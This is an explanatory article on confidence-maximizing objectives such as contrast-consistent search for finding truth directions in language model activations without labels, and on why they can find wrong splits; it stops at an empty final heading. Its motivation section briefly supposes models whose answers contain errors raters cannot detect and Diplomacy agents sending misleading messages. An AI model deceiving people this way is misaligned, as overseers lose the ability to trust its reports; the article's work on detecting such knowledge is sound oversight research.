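# How confidence-maximizing objectives can find the wrong structure in unlabeled model activations

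## What is a confidence objective, and how is it used on activations without labels?

A confidence objective is a training loss that falls as a classifier's predictions on unlabeled data move away from 50/50 and toward a definite answer. Machine-learning researchers have used such losses since the early 2000s, at first to get more out of a small set of labeled examples. More recently, they have applied them to a language model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, hoping to find what the model represents as true without having to decide what is true themselves. But a classifier can confidently divide most data sets in more than one way.

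In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) trained small classifiers without labels on a language model's activations for a set of movie reviews. The classifiers separated positive reviews from negative ones well. The researchers then added one of two irrelevant words, "Banana" or "Shed", at random to the end of each prompt and trained new classifiers. Many of these separated the "Banana" prompts from the "Shed" prompts and did no better than chance on sentiment.

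### Activations and probes

A neural network processes an input in layers, and each layer computes a long list of numbers, called a vector, from the list before it. These vectors are the network's activations. In a language model, every token (a word or a piece of one) has its own vector at every layer. A vector of d numbers is a point in d-dimensional space, so taking one vector from each of a thousand reviews gives a cloud of a thousand points. If the network represents sentiment in a simple way, the positive and negative reviews lie in different parts of the cloud.

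A linear probe is a small classifier that looks for such a division. It multiplies each number in the activation φ by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant b, and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1:

p = σ(θ·φ + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The function σ is the sigmoid, so a weighted sum of 0 gives p = 0.5, a sum of 1 gives 0.73 and a sum of 3 gives 0.95. The weights θ define a direction in the space, and the probe's output depends only on how far along that direction a point lies.

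*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced linear probes and compared them to thermometers, because a probe measures one layer without changing the network. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, the probes' error rate fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the deepest layer measured. No layer can hold more information about the image than the layer before it, so the improvement must come from deeper layers arranging the information in a form that can be extracted with a weighted sum. A probe's failure at some layer is therefore weak evidence that the information is missing there.

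Probes are still in everyday use. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) uses probes to recover a sentence's subject, verb and object from a model's activations with high accuracy. One baseline in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) is a linear probe that averages its weighted sum of activations over all tokens in a text.

### Why do without labels?

To train an ordinary probe for sentiment, someone labels each review as positive or negative, and training adjusts θ and b until p agrees with the labels. People can label sentiment easily, but they may be unable to label the truth of difficult statements, or may label it wrongly. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) points out that a model that imitates human text may reproduce human errors, and that a model trained on human ratings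 of its answers may produce errors the raters cannot detect. Labels from the same people would introduce the same errors into a probe. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) warns that the problem may get worse as models move into domains where human feedback is less reliable.

Even careful labeling leaves some difficulties. As Farquhar and colleagues note, a researcher studying what a model knows has no labels for that, only labels for what people think they know. Where the model is right and people are wrong, training on human labels pushes the probe away from the model's correct answer. Burns and colleagues also imagine agents that learn to play the board game Diplomacy, in which players have reason to lie. The agents' messages would be misleading, but their activations might still distinguish lies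 from honest messages, and a method that needs neither the messages nor human judgments about them could find the difference.

### Confidence as low entropy

The usual measure of a prediction's uncertainty is its entropy. For a yes-no prediction with probability p, the binary entropy in bits is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The entropy of a two-class prediction with probability p is largest at p = 0.5, where it equals 1 bit, the same as a fair coin flip. It is 0.84 bits at p = 0.73, 0.29 bits at p = 0.95, and 0 at p = 0 or 1. Entropy minimization, the standard confidence objective, lowers the average entropy over the unlabeled data. *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization* (Grandvalet and Bengio, 2004) added this average, with an adjustable weight λ, to the ordinary loss on labeled examples. In that setting, the labeled examples determine what the classes mean, and the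 entropy term only helps place the boundary between them. Without labels, only the entropy term remains.

A probe can lower its entropy without changing any of its answers. Multiplying θ and b by three moves a point with a weighted sum of 1 to a sum of 3, which raises its probability from 0.73 to 0.95 and cuts its entropy by about two thirds, but leaves it on the same side of the boundary. High confidence alone is therefore no evidence that a probe has found anything. If the size of the weights is limited, the objective becomes informative about direction, because the probe can then become more confident only by choosing a direction and a boundary that leave the points further from the boundary.

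### Contrast-consistent search

Burns and colleagues built the best-known confidence objective for activations, contrast-consistent search (CCS). Besides rewarding confidence, CCS uses the fact that "yes" and "no" cannot both be correct answers to a clear-cut question. Using this fact requires no labels.

The procedure starts with questions such as "Are cats mammals?" The researcher turns each one into a contrast pair, two texts that differ only in the answer given. The text ending in "Yes" is called x⁺ and the text ending in "No" is called x⁻. One is true and the other false, but the researcher doesn't need to know which. The language model processes both texts, and the researcher records the activation of the last token of each at a chosen layer.

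The two activations differ because one text is true and the other false, but also because one ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and the word probably makes the bigger difference. To remove the word's effect, Burns and colleagues subtract the mean activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text's activation, and do the same separately for the "No" texts. Suppose, for example, that along some direction "Yes" adds 5 and "No" subtracts 5, while truth adds 1 and falsehood subtracts 1. A question whose answer is yes then gives 6 for x⁺ and −6 for x⁻, and a question whose answer is no gives 4 and −4, so a boundary at zero separates the two words. If the data contain equal numbers of both kinds of question, the group means are 5 and −5. Subtracting them leaves 1 and −1 for the question whose answer is yes, and −1 and 1 for the question whose answer is no, so the same boundary now separates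 true texts from false ones.

This normalization works cleanly because the example is balanced. If every question had the answer yes, the means would be 6 and −6, and subtracting them would remove the information about truth along with the effect of the word. Canavan and colleagues tested this on solutions to school mathematics problems. CCS did worse when every training solution was correct, but when every one was incorrect, it did about as well as on balanced data, or better. The second result surprised them, and the reasoning above does not explain it.

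Training then adjusts the probe to minimize the sum of two losses, averaged over all pairs:

- consistency loss: [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²
- confidence loss: min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. Alone it has a useless minimum, since a probe that outputs 0.5 for every text is perfectly consistent. The confidence loss is there to exclude that answer. It has a useless minimum of its own, a probe that outputs 0 for every text and so rejects both answers to every question, and the consistency loss excludes that one. (The confidence loss drops only for outputs near 0, a lopsidedness that Farquhar and colleagues correct with a symmetrized version.)

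For a pair with p(x⁺) = 0.9 and p(x⁻) = 0.2, the consistency loss is [0.9 − 0.8]² = 0.01, the confidence loss is 0.2² = 0.04, and the total is 0.05. The table lists this pair with three others.

| p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

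To answer a question, the trained probe averages p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻). For the pair 0.9 and 0.2 the average is 0.85, which favors "Yes". Swapping the two outputs gives 0.15, which favors "No", with the same loss. CCS therefore sorts questions into two groups without determining which group is "Yes". Burns and colleagues use labels to try both assignments on the test data and report the better accuracy, so a reported score cannot fall below 50%. They also sketch a way to choose the assignment without labels. If two statements land in different groups, one of them is false, so joining them with "and" produces a false statement, and the group that statement lands in is the false one.

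The confidence loss does more than keep outputs away from 0.5. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, retrained CCS probes on five data sets with one of the two loss terms removed, using activations from the language model Llama-2-7b. Mean accuracy ranged from 81% to 100% across the data sets with the confidence loss alone, and from 60% to 70% with the consistency loss alone. They then prevented the 0.5 answer by other means, fixing the length of θ and discarding directions along which the activations do not vary, but the consistency loss alone still did poorly.

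Schouten and Bloem explain this geometrically. If a probe's weights have a fixed length, its outputs can be far from 0.5 only when the activations vary widely along the probe's direction, so the confidence loss favors directions of high variance. Without that loss, a probe can learn a direction along which the activations barely vary, where the two outputs add up to 1 only because both are close to 0.5. On movie reviews, probes they trained on confidence alone had an average cosine similarity above 0.5 with the direction of greatest variance (1 would mean the same direction, 0 a right angle). Favoring high variance helps when the target variable, the feature the researcher wants, is a major source of variance, but the loss does so just as strongly when the target variable is a minor source.

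Burns and colleagues also tried a probe based directly on variance. For each question, they subtracted the normalized "No" activation from the normalized "Yes" activation, then found the direction along which these differences vary most (their top principal component). They classified each question by whether its difference was positive or negative along that direction. This probe has no consistency or confidence loss, but in their tests it was nearly as accurate as CCS.

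### The right split, a wrong split and collapse

A split is a division of the data into two groups by some feature. Training without labels may find the right split, which follows the target variable. It may instead find a wrong but real split, which divides the data cleanly by a feature that the network represents but the researcher did not want, such as "Banana" against "Shed". Or it may end in collapse, where the classifier gives nearly every input the same confident answer.

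An example with four reviews shows how little the average entropy distinguishes these outcomes. Each review in the table is positive or negative and ends in one of the two words. The entries are a probe's outputs.

| Outcome | Positive, "Banana" | Positive, "Shed" | Negative, "Banana" | Negative, "Shed" | Average entropy | Entropy of the average output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right split | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
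| Wrong split | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| Collapse | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

Average entropy is the same in all three rows. With real data, collapse often has lower average entropy, because any boundary that runs through a cloud of points leaves the classifier uncertain about the points near it. Gomes, Krause and Perona (2010), in *Discriminative Clustering by Regularized Information Maximization*, observed that a classifier without labels can reduce its entropy by removing boundaries. To reward balance, they maximize the entropy of the average output minus the average entropy, with a penalty on large weights. In the table, that difference is 0.71 bits for both the right and wrong splits and 0 for collapse, so the balance term rules out collapse but doesn't distinguish between the two splits.

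Terms that favor equal groups can make a classifier worse when the true groups are unequal. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Deep Clustering* (2022), these terms are the most common protection against collapse, and they succeed on standard image benchmarks partly because those benchmarks contain equal numbers of each class. Canavan and colleagues give the example of searching for malicious code, where most of the available examples are harmless. If 99 scripts in 100 are safe, a perfect classifier labels almost all of them safe and looks much like a collapsed one, and a term that favors equal groups pushes it toward a worse answer. Gomes and colleagues allow for other proportions, provided the researcher knows roughly what they are.

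CCS has no balance term, and its loss permits one form of collapse. A probe that outputs 1 for every "Yes" text and 0 for every "No" text has a loss of zero, even though it answers "Yes" to every question. Normalization prevents this by subtracting each group's mean from its activations. The probe's weighted sum then averages to the constant b in both groups, so no linear probe can place all of one group above zero and all of the other below it. The subtraction gives no comparable protection against a wrong split that sorts half the questions one way and half the other.

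## Why should confident predictions follow the true classes?

In the four-review example, average entropy was the same for the right split and the wrong one, so we need another reason to expect training on entropy to find the true classes. Grandvalet and Bengio offered one in 2004 for semi-supervised learning, where only a few examples have labels. Their argument starts from the problem that unlabeled examples have no effect on standard classifier training.

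### What unlabeled points add to the likelihood

A probabilistic classifier gives each input x a probability p(y|x) for every class y. Maximum-likelihood training picks the parameters θ that make the observed labels most probable. A review labeled positive adds log p(positive|x) to the log-likelihood, so training raises that probability. An unlabeled review could belong to either class, so it adds the logarithm of p(positive|x) + p(negative|x). That sum is 1 for every θ, so each unlabeled review adds log 1 = 0, and unlabeled reviews don't affect which θ training picks, however many there are.

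The calculation assumes that labels are missing for reasons unrelated to the class. Grandvalet and Bengio mention opinion polls as an exception in a later chapter for Chapelle, Schölkopf and Zien's *Semi-Supervised Learning* (2006), since people who refuse to answer may be hiding a preference they find shameful. The calculation also assumes that the researcher models only the classes given the inputs, not the distribution of the inputs. Ganev and Aitchison (2020), in *Semi-supervised learning objectives as log-likelihoods in a generative model of data curation*, use Bayes' rule to reach the same result, that seeing inputs without labels does not change the probability of any θ.

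Unlabeled data can therefore help only if we assume some link between where the inputs lie and which classes they belong to. Grandvalet and Bengio acknowledge that no such assumption suits every problem.

### From little overlap to low entropy

They link confident predictions to the true classes by assuming that the classes overlap little. The assumption comes from older statistical results on mixtures of two distributions, in which an unlabeled example carries less information the more the classes overlap. They reason that unlabeled data are mainly worth using when the classes are separated, so a method that uses such data may as well assume separation. This is not evidence that real classes are well separated.

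One measure of class overlap is the conditional entropy H(Y|X), the uncertainty about the class that remains once the input is known, averaged over inputs. If the input determines the class, H(Y|X) is 0.

To get from this assumption to a training criterion, Grandvalet and Bengio write it as a prior, a probability distribution over θ that the researcher holds before seeing any labels. Many priors would make the conditional entropy small on average. They choose the one that assumes the least beyond that, which has the form P(θ) ∝ exp(−λ H(Y|X)). The less overlap the researcher expects, the larger λ is. Adding the logarithm of the prior to the log-likelihood gives

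C(θ) = Σ log p(yᵢ|xᵢ) − λ Σ H(p(·|xⱼ))

where the first sum runs over the labeled points i and the second over the unlabeled points j. Training maximizes C. (Using the mean entropy in place of the sum only rescales λ.)

The second sum in this formula replaces H(Y|X), an unknown property of the data, with the entropy of the classifier's own predictions. The two can differ because a classifier can be certain about points whose class is ambiguous.

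### Why the boundary settles where data are sparse

A smooth classifier's output changes gradually from 0.05 to 0.95, so its predictions are uncertain in a band around its boundary, and every unlabeled point in that band adds entropy. Suppose the inputs are single numbers, half of them at −2 and half at 2, and the classifier is p = σ(3(x − c)), with its boundary at c. The average entropy is 0.025 bits when the boundary is at 0, midway between the groups, but rises to 0.50 bits when the boundary is at 2, because half the points then have p = 0.5.

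A boundary at 10 has lower entropy than either, almost exactly zero, but only through collapse. In semi-supervised learning, one labeled example from each group is enough to make that a very poor solution. Pavlidis, Hofmeyr and Tasoulis (2015) face the same problem in *Minimum Density Hyperplanes*, where they search directly for the flat boundary with the least data along it. They project the data onto the direction perpendicular to the boundary and estimate the density of the projected points where the boundary crosses. Moving the boundary far enough into the tail makes this density arbitrarily low, so they allow only boundaries within a set number of standard deviations of the mean. For a linear probe, the projected points correspond to its weighted sums, so a "sparse" region is a gap in the histogram of those sums.

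Confident predictions should follow the true classes if the cluster assumption holds, which Chapelle and colleagues state as the assumption that points in the same cluster probably share a class. This is equivalent to assuming that the boundary between classes lies in a low-density region, since a boundary through a dense region would cut a cluster in two. In their example of handwritten digits, an image exactly on the boundary between 0 and 1 would look like a very elongated zero, which people seldom write. They add that if objects formed a dense continuum, people would be unlikely to have sorted them into classes. That is a fair reason to expect gaps between classes that people have named, but the widest gap in a data set may not separate the classes a particular researcher has in mind.

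Some gaps also come from how the data was compiled. Ganev and Aitchison note that the makers of standard image collections such as CIFAR-10, which has small photographs in ten classes, left out ambiguous images. Suppose two annotators label each image independently and the compiler keeps only the images on which they agree. An image with a class probability of 0.5 is kept half the time, and one with 0.95 is kept about 91% of the time, so the data is thinner near the boundary. Even an unlabeled image in such a collection is informative, because its presence shows that the annotators agreed. Ganev and Aitchison prove that the negative entropy, multiplied by a constant, is a lower bound on the log-probability of that agreement. They also found, using matched sets of galaxy images, that semi-supervised training helped much more on curated images than on uncurated ones. Good results on curated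 benchmarks are therefore weak evidence that confidence will find the right classes in raw data.

### Why the classifier must be smooth

The argument requires that the uncertain band have some width. A classifier flexible enough to switch from 0 to 1 between two neighboring points can reach zero entropy with its boundary almost anywhere. Grandvalet and Bengio note that their substitution fails for such "wiggly" functions, so they add weight decay, a penalty on large weights that keeps the transition gradual. In *Learning from Partial Labels with Minimum Entropy* (2004), a technical report on the same method, they also warn that the entropy term biases the classifier toward overconfidence, even where it improves the boundary.

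Without enough smoothness, a model can become confident while putting its boundary in the wrong place. *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms* (Oliver, Odena and colleagues, 2018) shows this with a small neural network trained with entropy minimization on toy data, two interlocking crescents with a few labeled points. The sensible boundary runs between the crescents. After 1,000 steps, the network was extremely confident at every point, but its boundary cut through the crescents, weaving around individual points.

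On the same data, methods that penalize a change in output when the input changes slightly found the gap. Training on 4,000 CIFAR-10 labels alone gave an error rate of 20.3%. Virtual adversarial training, one of these methods, cut it to 13.9%, and adding entropy minimization cut it to 13.1%. Most of the gain came from applying this penalty to the unlabeled images, with relatively little from confidence.

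Limits on the weights matter even for linear probes, whose boundaries can't curve around individual points. When a space has more dimensions than there are data points, a flat boundary can still split the points into almost any two groups.

The size of the weights also determines which points set the boundary. If two points lie at distances 1 and 2 from the boundary and the weight vector has length 10, their weighted sums are 10 and 20, and the nearer point has more than 10,000 times the entropy of the farther one. Only the nearest points then have much influence. Grandvalet and Bengio prove that, for linear classifiers whose labeled examples can be separated by a flat boundary, the best solution approaches the maximum-margin boundary as the limit on the weights rises. This boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest point, labeled or not, so a stray point in a gap can shift it. With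 smaller weights, many points contribute and one stray point matters less.

### Training on one's own guesses

In self-training, which researchers have used since the 1960s, a classifier learns from the labeled examples, labels the unlabeled examples it is confident about, and then learns again from both. Grandvalet and Bengio identify this as the λ = 1 case of their criterion.

In each round, the training procedure in their 2006 chapter gives every unlabeled point a target by raising the current class probabilities to the power 1/(1 − λ) and rescaling them to add up to 1. It then fits the classifier to these targets. At λ = 0, the target equals the current prediction, so fitting to the unlabeled points alone would not change the classifier. At λ = 0.5, a prediction of 0.80 gets a target of 0.94. As λ approaches 1, the target for the most likely class approaches 1, so the procedure uses the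 classifier's own guess as if it were a label supplied by a person.

Setting λ below 1 gives these guesses less influence. Grandvalet and Bengio also recommend raising λ slowly, because the criterion usually has several local optima and training can get stuck in a poor one. This makes that outcome less likely but doesn't rule it out.

The same principle applies to training language models. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) study reinforcement learning that rewards a model for confident or self-consistent answers when there are no known correct answers to check against. They find that such rewards amplify the model's initial preferences. This works when the model is initially more confident in correct answers, and fails badly when it isn't.

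### Two clusters in 50 dimensions

Grandvalet and Bengio first tested their criterion on artificial data that suit it. They drew two equally common classes from Gaussian distributions in 50 dimensions, centered at (a, a, …, a) and (−a, −a, …, −a), with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. By varying a, they set the Bayes error, the error rate of the best possible classifier, at 1%, 2.5%, 5%, 10% or 20%. They used 50, 100 or 200 labeled examples and between 1 and 100 times as many unlabeled ones. In total, they tested 75 settings, with ten training samples for each.

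The classifier was logistic regression, which has the same form as a linear probe. The comparison model was a Gaussian mixture, which describes the whole distribution of the inputs as two clouds and so, unlike logistic regression, uses unlabeled points in its likelihood. The mixture model's training started from the true parameters, which gave it a large advantage.

| Method | Average test error |
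|---|---|
| Best possible classifier | 7.7% |
| Logistic regression, all labels known | 10.4% |
| Logistic regression with entropy minimization | 14.1% |
| Logistic regression, labeled examples only | 14.9% |
| Gaussian mixture model | 15.6% |

On average, knowing all the labels would have cut the error by 4.5 percentage points, and entropy minimization cut it by 0.8. The gains varied a good deal and were largest where the classes overlapped least. With a Bayes error of 5%, three unlabeled examples for each labeled one were enough for a considerable improvement.

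Overlap hurts because it removes the gap between the classes. At a Bayes error of 1%, the two centers are about 4.7 standard deviations apart, with a deep gap between them. At 20%, the hardest setting, they are only 1.7 apart. Two equal bell curves have a gap between them only if their centers are more than 2 standard deviations apart, so at 20% there is no gap, and the true boundary runs through the densest part of the data.

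The mixture model was less accurate despite its advantage because it has far more parameters to estimate. Its covariance matrix alone has 1,275 separate entries, while logistic regression has 51 parameters in total. With 100 unlabeled examples per labeled one, the mixture model eventually became the more accurate of the two, but this depended on the data really being two Gaussian clouds. When Grandvalet and Bengio drew 2% of the examples from a much wider cloud, the mixture model did worse at every sample size than logistic regression trained on the labels alone, while entropy minimization kept improving as they added unlabeled data.

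### When the class boundary cuts through the clusters

Grandvalet and Bengio then deliberately broke the cluster assumption. They kept the two clouds but assigned an example to the first class if its second coordinate was larger than its first, and to the second class otherwise. Each cloud's center has equal coordinates, so the new class boundary passes through the middle of each cloud. Each cloud is split evenly between the classes, so knowing which cloud an example came from gives no information about its class.

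The classes in this test do not overlap. The coordinates determine the class, so H(Y|X) is zero and the assumption in Grandvalet and Bengio's prior holds perfectly. When classes form separate clusters, low conditional entropy implies that the boundary lies in a sparse region, but that inference fails here because these classes do not form separate clusters.

The entropy term strongly favors the wrong boundary here. With a = 0.23, the value in the paper's plots, and a weight vector of length 3, the average entropy is about 0.52 bits for the true class boundary and 0.21 bits for a boundary in the gap between the clouds. That second boundary classifies half the examples correctly, which is no better than guessing.

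Even so, logistic regression with entropy minimization did nearly as well as logistic regression trained on the labels alone, because ten-fold cross-validation was used to choose λ, the weight on the entropy term. This procedure divides the labeled examples into ten parts, trains on nine of them plus the unlabeled data, and measures accuracy on the tenth, rotating through the parts for each candidate value of λ. Large values gave poor accuracy on the held-out labels, so the procedure chose values near zero, which effectively switched off the entropy term. The mixture model had no such weight, and its error rose steadily as Grandvalet and Bengio added unlabeled data, although they had again given it a favorable start.

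They present this result as robustness to violations of the cluster assumption. That is fair for the whole procedure, but the robustness came entirely from the labels. Without labels, changing λ only shifts the balance between confidence and weight decay, and setting it to zero leaves nothing to learn from. There are also no held-out labels to test which value is better or whether every value is bad. If some constraint ruled out collapse, training a classifier on these data without labels would favor the gap between the clouds over the true boundary, and the loss would not reveal the mistake.

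A few labels would expose an error this large, because the wrong boundary classifies only half the examples correctly. A smaller loss of accuracy is harder to detect. An error rate of 10% measured on 50 examples has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, which is more than many semi-supervised methods gain or lose. *Robust Semi-supervised Least Squares Classification by Implicit Constraints* (2015) reports that cross-validation is very unstable when labels are scarce, so a classifier built on low-density separation can end up worse than one trained on the labeled examples alone.

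### Faces grouped by person

Grandvalet and Bengio ran only one experiment on real data, using 375 gray-level photographs of faces showing seven expressions: anger, fear, disgust, joy, sadness, surprise and neutral. They labeled a tenth of the pictures, tested on the rest, and repeated this ten times. Random guessing has an error rate of 86%, and people have one of about 20%.

Logistic regression with a kernel, which allows curved boundaries, had an error of 53.6% when trained on the labeled pictures alone and 52.0% with entropy minimization. The difference is within the variation between runs, so it is little evidence for or against the method. Two local methods did much worse. Nearest-neighbor classification, which gives each picture the label of the most similar labeled one, had an error of 63.1%. The "consistency method", which spreads labels step by step from each picture to similar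 ones, had an error of 63.8%, even though Grandvalet and Bengio had tuned its settings on the test data.

Grandvalet and Bengio suspected that the local methods were grouping the pictures by person. The collection has several photographs of each person with different expressions, and two pictures of one person may well look more alike than two smiles on different people. If so, the data did contain real clusters, but they matched identity rather than the labeled expressions. Grandvalet and Bengio offered this only as a possible explanation and did not report how often a picture's nearest neighbor showed the same person.

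## What can unlabeled data alone determine?

Recovering a target variable requires finding the clusters, deciding which clusters belong together, and naming the resulting groups (which one is "true" and which "false"). Enough unlabeled data can solve the first problem, but the other two require labels or further assumptions.

### Full knowledge of the inputs

In *Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help?*, Ben-David, Lu and Pál (2008) consider an idealized learning method that is given the complete probability distribution of the inputs, as if it had infinite unlabeled data. They ask how many labels it still needs to get within ε of the best possible error rate with probability at least 1 − δ.

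In the simplest case that Ben-David and colleagues study, each input is a single number drawn from a continuous distribution, and its label is always 1 up to some unknown threshold and 0 above it. A method without unlabeled data can put its threshold at the largest number labeled 1, and needs at most ln(1/δ)/ε labels. A method that uses the distribution can put its threshold between the largest number labeled 1 and the smallest labeled 0, at the point that splits the probability between them in half. It needs at most (ln(1/δ) + ln 2)/(2ε) labels. For ε = δ = 0.01, that is 265 labels instead of 461. Ben-David and colleagues prove that, for small ε, no method can succeed with many fewer than half of ln(1/δ)/ε labels, so access to the input distribution reduces the number of labels needed by at most a factor of about 2.

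This result holds even when the data form clusters. Stretching the dense parts of the number line can spread the inputs evenly, and a threshold is still a threshold afterward. A method that knows the distribution can do this stretching itself, so it faces the same problem with two clusters as with a flat distribution. The clusters don't help because the theorem concerns the worst case over all thresholds, including one through the middle of a cluster.

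Ben-David and colleagues conjectured that the saving is at most a constant factor for every type of classifier. *Semi-supervised Learning and Improved Generalization* (Mey and Loog, 2020) reviews later results, which depend on the VC dimension, the largest number of points that classifiers of a given type can label in every possible way. For finite VC dimension and labels without mistakes, Darnstädt, Simon and Szörényi (2013) proved a bound close to the conjectured one. The saving is at most a factor proportional to the VC dimension and to log(1/ε), provided the method without unlabeled data is allowed twice the error. The conjecture is false for some types with infinite VC dimension.

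A linear probe on d numbers has VC dimension d + 1. For activations with thousands of numbers, the "constant" in this bound could be in the thousands, so the bound does not rule out that unlabeled data could greatly reduce the number of labels needed.

The counterexamples with infinite VC dimension are only weakly encouraging because they need an unlimited supply of unlabeled data. Göpfert, Ben-David and colleagues (2019) prove in *When can unlabeled data improve the learning rate?* that if the number of unlabeled examples depends only on the number of labeled ones, unlabeled data can't make an unlearnable problem learnable. Given enough labeled examples, a supervised method could discard some of the labels and run the semi-supervised method on the result. Any problem the semi-supervised method can learn is therefore learnable from labeled data alone.

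### When labels follow the clusters

The savings can be much larger if the cluster assumption holds. Rigollet (2007), in *Generalization Error Bounds in Semi-supervised Classification Under the Cluster Assumption*, states it precisely enough to prove error bounds. A cluster is roughly a connected region where the data density is at least λ, a threshold the researcher chooses. The assumption is that the more likely label is the same everywhere within a cluster. Lowering λ extends the clusters into sparser regions, which makes the assumption stronger.

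Rigollet's method estimates the clusters from the unlabeled data and gives each one the majority label of the labeled points inside it. If the clusters are known exactly and there are n labeled points, the method's expected error on the clusters exceeds the lowest possible error by at most

2 Σ wⱼ exp(−n wⱼ²/2)

where wⱼ is cluster j's share of the data multiplied by the lead of its majority label. Suppose there are two clusters of equal size, each with 90% of one label and 10% of the other. The lead is 0.8, so each wⱼ is 0.4. With 50 labels the bound is 2.9 percentage points, and with 100 it is 0.05. Under the 1/√n rate that is typical without such assumptions, doubling the labels would cut the excess error by only 29%.

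When the method has to estimate the clusters, the bound gains a term that shrinks as a power of the number of unlabeled points. More unlabeled data reduces that term but can't replace the votes. With n = 0, the first part of the bound is 1.6 in this example, which guarantees nothing because an error rate can't exceed 1. Rigollet also shows that unlabeled data cannot improve the rate outside the clusters, where the assumption doesn't apply.

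Singh, Nowak and Zhu (2008), in *Unlabeled data*, ask when unlabeled points locate clusters that the labeled points could not locate by themselves. The answer depends on the gap between clusters compared with the typical distance between neighboring points. In d dimensions, that distance is about n^(−1/d) for n labeled points and m^(−1/d) for m unlabeled ones. In a square with sides of length 1, 100 labeled points lie about 0.1 apart and a million unlabeled points about 0.001 apart. Leaving out constants and logarithms, this gives three cases:

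| Gap between clusters | Labeled points resolve it | Unlabeled points resolve it | Unlabeled data help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 0.02 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 0.0002 | No | No | No |

Unlabeled data can also help when clusters overlap. In a model where the density jumps at the edge of the overlap, enough unlabeled points reveal the jump.

In many dimensions, these distances shrink slowly as points are added. In ten dimensions, 100 points lie about 0.63 apart and a million still lie about 0.25 apart. Singh and colleagues compare error rates assuming that the number of unlabeled examples, m, is much larger than n^(2d), where n is the number of labeled examples and d is the number of dimensions. For 100 labels, n^(2d) is 10⁸ in two dimensions and 10⁴⁰ in ten. However, their clusters can have very irregular shapes. Sinha and Belkin (2007), in *The Value of Labeled and Unlabeled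 Examples when the Model is Imperfect*, point out that the number of examples needed to estimate a density grows exponentially with the dimension in general, but only polynomially for a mixture of Gaussian clouds. Finding clusters in activations is therefore realistic only if the clusters have a simple shape.

### Why the theorems do not contradict each other

Ben-David and colleagues allow any labeling by a classifier of the given type, including one that cuts through the clusters, so knowing where the clusters are helps little. It helps a great deal when labelings don't cut through the clusters, as Rigollet, and Singh and colleagues, assume.

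Ben-David and colleagues also argue that under Rigollet's version of the cluster assumption, the saving is at most a factor of about d, the number of dimensions. This appears to conflict with Rigollet's bound, which falls exponentially when every wⱼ stays above some fixed value. The difference lies in how evenly the labels within a cluster may be divided. If w can be anything, the worst case for a single cluster is w = 1/√n, where the bound is about 1.2/√n. When labels are nearly evenly divided, the majority is hard to find, even for someone who knows the cluster's exact outline.

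Singh and colleagues also explain why some earlier work found no improvement in rates. If the gap is fixed and the number of labels keeps growing, the labeled points eventually resolve the gap too. But for any given number of labels, some gaps are too small for the labeled points to resolve. Göpfert and colleagues object that this comparison changes the set of problems to suit the sample sizes, keeping only those whose gaps the unlabeled points can resolve and the labeled points can't. The objection matters for claims about long-run rates, but less for a researcher whose sample sizes are fixed at, say, 100 labels and a million unlabeled activations.

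The cluster assumption also does not guarantee that the best boundary is where the data is sparsest. Ben-David and colleagues give an example in which one class has a narrow bell curve and the other a wide one. A boundary at the point of lowest density between them makes about a quarter more errors than the best threshold. In a more extreme example that does not use bell curves, it makes about twice as many errors as the best threshold.

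### Four clusters and several possible targets

Farquhar and colleagues added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to movie reviews. Assuming that positive and negative reviews are equally common, and that each kind is equally likely to get either word, the activations form four clusters, each with a quarter of the data. Even if the unlabeled data reveal these clusters perfectly, they can be divided into two equal groups in the three ways listed in the table, where the groups are marked 1 and 0.

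| Cluster | Sentiment | Added word | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, "Banana" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Positive, "Shed" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Negative, "Banana" | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Negative, "Shed" | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last column groups positive "Banana" reviews with negative "Shed" reviews, which is odd but as well defined as the other groupings. All three columns give every review in a cluster the same label, so all three satisfy the cluster assumption. The distribution of the inputs is the same whichever column the researcher wants, so even an infinite number of unlabeled reviews would be no evidence for one over another.

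If the four cluster centers form a square, a linear probe can't produce the "combination" split, because no flat boundary separates one pair of opposite corners from the other. It can still split the data by sentiment or by the added word. If the clusters are round and equally wide, and the two features move the activations by the same distance, reflecting the square across a diagonal swaps sentiment with the added word but leaves the distribution of activations unchanged. A method that uses only the activations can then choose between the two features only by chance, for example through its random starting weights. If one feature moves the activations further, a method can favor it, but the larger distance doesn't show that it is the target variable.

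A few correct labels are enough to identify the target variable. There are 16 ways to assign binary labels to four clusters, and without further assumptions the researcher needs a correct label from each cluster. If the researcher knows that the target variable divides the clusters two and two, six labelings remain (three splits, each with two ways to name the sides), and correct labels from any three clusters identify the right one. Labels from a single cluster can't distinguish between the three splits, no matter how many labels the researcher has.

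The number of labels needed grows with the number of clusters. Ben-David and colleagues prove that if the classifiers can label b equally large clusters in every possible way and the labels are noisy, even a method given the full input distribution needs at least on the order of b/ε² labels.

### Naming the two groups

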